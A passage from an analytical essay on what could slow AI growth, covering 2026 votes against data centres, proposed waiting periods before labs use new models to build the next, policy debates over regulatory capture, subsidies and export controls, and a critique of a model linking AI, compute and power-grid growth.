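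The 30 GW estimate is a better guide to the likely delay because it covers only capacity due in one year. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 62.2 GW in 2028. If 30 GW of that opened a year late, the country would end 2028 about six months behind schedule. Capacity due in 2027 is less likely to be late, since about three quarters of it was already under construction in the 20 largest states.

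Thomas expects pauses and new rules, not permanent bans. A pause that ends on schedule causes a one-off delay. The delay could become a lasting slowdown if states kept renewing the pause, or if each new wave of data centres led to new pauses.

### What opponents want, and where projects go

Voters' main complaints were about bills, water, noise and land rather than AI. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution to the list, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years. An organiser quoted by Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, said some rural Texans resented tax breaks for data centres while their schools were closing. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, includes the rapid growth of AI infrastructure among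 voters' concerns, but this is a concern about buildings rather than AI itself.

The ballot results are weak evidence that Americans want to delegate less to AI, because a 25-megawatt limit in an Ohio town doesn't stop its residents or its council from using AI that runs elsewhere.

New York plans to use its moratorium to study data centres' energy demand and to make them pay more for power or supply their own. Using the delay this way may solve the problem of electricity bills, but it does nothing to settle which decisions AI should make.

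Of the 20 main-party candidates for governor whom Barkin and colleagues followed, nine wanted a pause and 11 wanted conditions, with little difference between the parties. Conditions slow construction less than a pause would, because a developer can pay for a grid upgrade or change its cooling system and keep building. Opposition might also fade if bills stopped rising. But the industry can't easily overcome it with political spending. Ruddock reports that political groups friendly to AI spent millions on the elections and achieved little.

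It is hard to trace where blocked projects went. Wallstreetcn reports that the largest operators reduce their risk by choosing places with friendly policies and by investing directly in the grid. Texas and Ohio used to be friendly in this way. Virginia and Mississippi, which held no state elections this November, are possible alternatives, as are the Gulf countries. A developer who moves a project may have to join another queue for a grid connection, which can delay the project by years. Pauses in several large states at once would slow AI more than the same pauses one after another, because developers would have fewer places to go.

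### Slowing down on purpose

Some people inside AI companies want the option of a deliberate delay. In July, 1,134 employees signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" on the day it appeared, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

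Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. All might be safer if everyone slowed down, but each gains by continuing, whatever the others do. A law or an enforceable agreement could change that incentive.

Amodei's September essay proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among democracies, then a worldwide agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds an outline for American legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Parekh reports that Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait and postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits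 Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei says would help. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

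David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control (AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026)). In September, he had told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reports that Sacks would rather let people sue over harmful products than make companies seek approval. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

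The charge of regulatory capture has some merit. Audits and resident evaluators take a larger share of a small company's budget than of Anthropic's. Amodei also wrote in his September essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a company winning the race shouldn't set its pace. But the waiting period itself would hurt the leaders most. The best open models are only about four months behind, so a 90-day wait would erase most of the leaders' advantage if the rule didn't apply to their followers.

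The American government has already delayed some models. Anthropic had to suspend two for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026).

### How a waiting rule differs from a shortage

A waiting rule and a compute shortage restrict different activities. When compute was scarce in early 2026, Anthropic limited paying customers' use while keeping most of its compute for research. A waiting rule would restrict research but still let customers use finished models. It could even increase delegation if developers sold customers some of the compute their researchers couldn't use.

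A shortage also tends to end itself, because high prices pay for new factories and power plants. A waiting rule creates no such incentive, so the delay can last as long as the law does. The rule can also be tied to evidence, for example by ending the wait only once evaluators are satisfied. But someone has to enforce it, because a company could secretly use a new model for research, whereas it can't run a data centre without electricity. Amodei therefore calls resident evaluators the key step in checking that companies keep their commitments.

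The rule could create an overhang of its own, because chips keep arriving during the wait. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the world's compute grows by about 25 per cent in 90 days, so a single wait would create a small overhang. A two-year pause would create a much larger one.

### Who would end a shortage?

Governments that want more AI can shorten the wait for power. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand. But Texas and Oregon froze state permits, and towns control zoning, so a faster federal process helps only where federal approval is the obstacle. It could help the pipeline for Project Jupiter, because its owner turned to federal regulators after New Mexico refused permission.

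States can also slow data centres that are already running. *What the midterms mean for data center developers in PJM* (Allsup, 2026) reports that newly elected leaders who campaigned on affordable energy will help write the rules on when data centres in the PJM grid region must cut their power use.

States have less power over data centre construction through subsidies than through permits. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, which is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion, and its newly elected senator James Talarico wants to end the exemption. If two thirds of Huang's $50 billion per gigawatt goes on chips and other equipment, the state's 6.25 per cent tax would add about $2.1 billion. That is roughly the cost of a six-month delay, on the cautious estimate of $1 billion a quarter in financing costs. Many developers would pay the tax and build anyway, but they couldn't build if the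 state stopped issuing the permits they need.

Public money for chip factories works slowly. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for American chip manufacturing, but a new factory takes four to five years to build, so the grants can more easily prevent a shortage in the 2030s than end one in 2027.

Rivalry between countries gives governments a reason to remove limits even when voters dislike data centres. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Rivalry can also prolong a shortage, as American export controls have done with chips in China. Governments would therefore find it hard to deliberately keep a worldwide limit on AI, but a shortage in one country could last as long as a rival controlled the supply.

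### Can AI relieve its own limits?

AI can also help produce the resources it lacks. In 2025, Google DeepMind said that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes algorithms, had found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, recovering 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide compute. AlphaEvolve also suggested a simplification to one of Google's AI chips. A one-off gain of 0.7 per cent equals less than three days of growth at 2.5-fold a year, so AI would need to find many such improvements to make a noticeable difference.

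Nogay (2026), in *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)*, makes a much stronger claim. AI uses energy but also helps to run power grids, and Nogay argues that this feedback accelerates AI's spread through infrastructure. The paper multiplies two scores between 0 and 1. One measures how far decisions have passed from people to AI, and the other, the coupling score, measures how deeply AI is embedded in infrastructure:

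$$TTP = AI_x \times ICC$$

Manufacturing, for instance, gets 0.80 on both scores and so 0.64 overall. Nogay calls the model conceptual and these values illustrative.

The equations do not support the claim about energy. They make energy demand proportional to compute, $E = \alpha C$, and let compute raise the coupling score, $dICC/dt = \beta f(C)$. But energy never limits compute, and no equation describes how compute grows. Deleting the energy equation would leave the acceleration unchanged. The equations also don't close the circle, because neither a higher coupling score nor a better grid increases compute. The paper's earlier equation for the coupling score has growth slowing as the score nears a ceiling, so the two equations for the score can conflict.

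A simple repair is to let power limit compute and let AI increase the supply of power. Suppose power for AI would grow at a continuous rate $g$ without AI's help, and each 1 per cent of extra compute lets AI find $\eta$ per cent more usable power. If compute always uses all the available power, and each unit of power supports a fixed amount of compute, compute grows at the rate

$$\frac{g}{1-\eta}$$

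With power growing 22 per cent a year, an $\eta$ of 0.1 raises the growth of compute to 25 per cent a year, and an $\eta$ of 0.5 raises it to 49 per cent. In both cases growth is faster but still steady. It would keep accelerating only if $\eta$ were at least 1, meaning that doubling compute would let AI at least double the power supply. Better grid management alone can't do that for long, because a grid has limited spare capacity. If AI could fit 10 per cent more power for data centres onto the existing grid, the gain would equal less than six months of growth. For a larger effect, AI would have to speed up the permitting and construction of power plants and lines.

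A power shortage could slow delegation to AI in offices while speeding it up in the grid control rooms that everyone depends on. A grid operator short of capacity may let AI decide which plants run and which customers cut back, so that it can connect more data centres.
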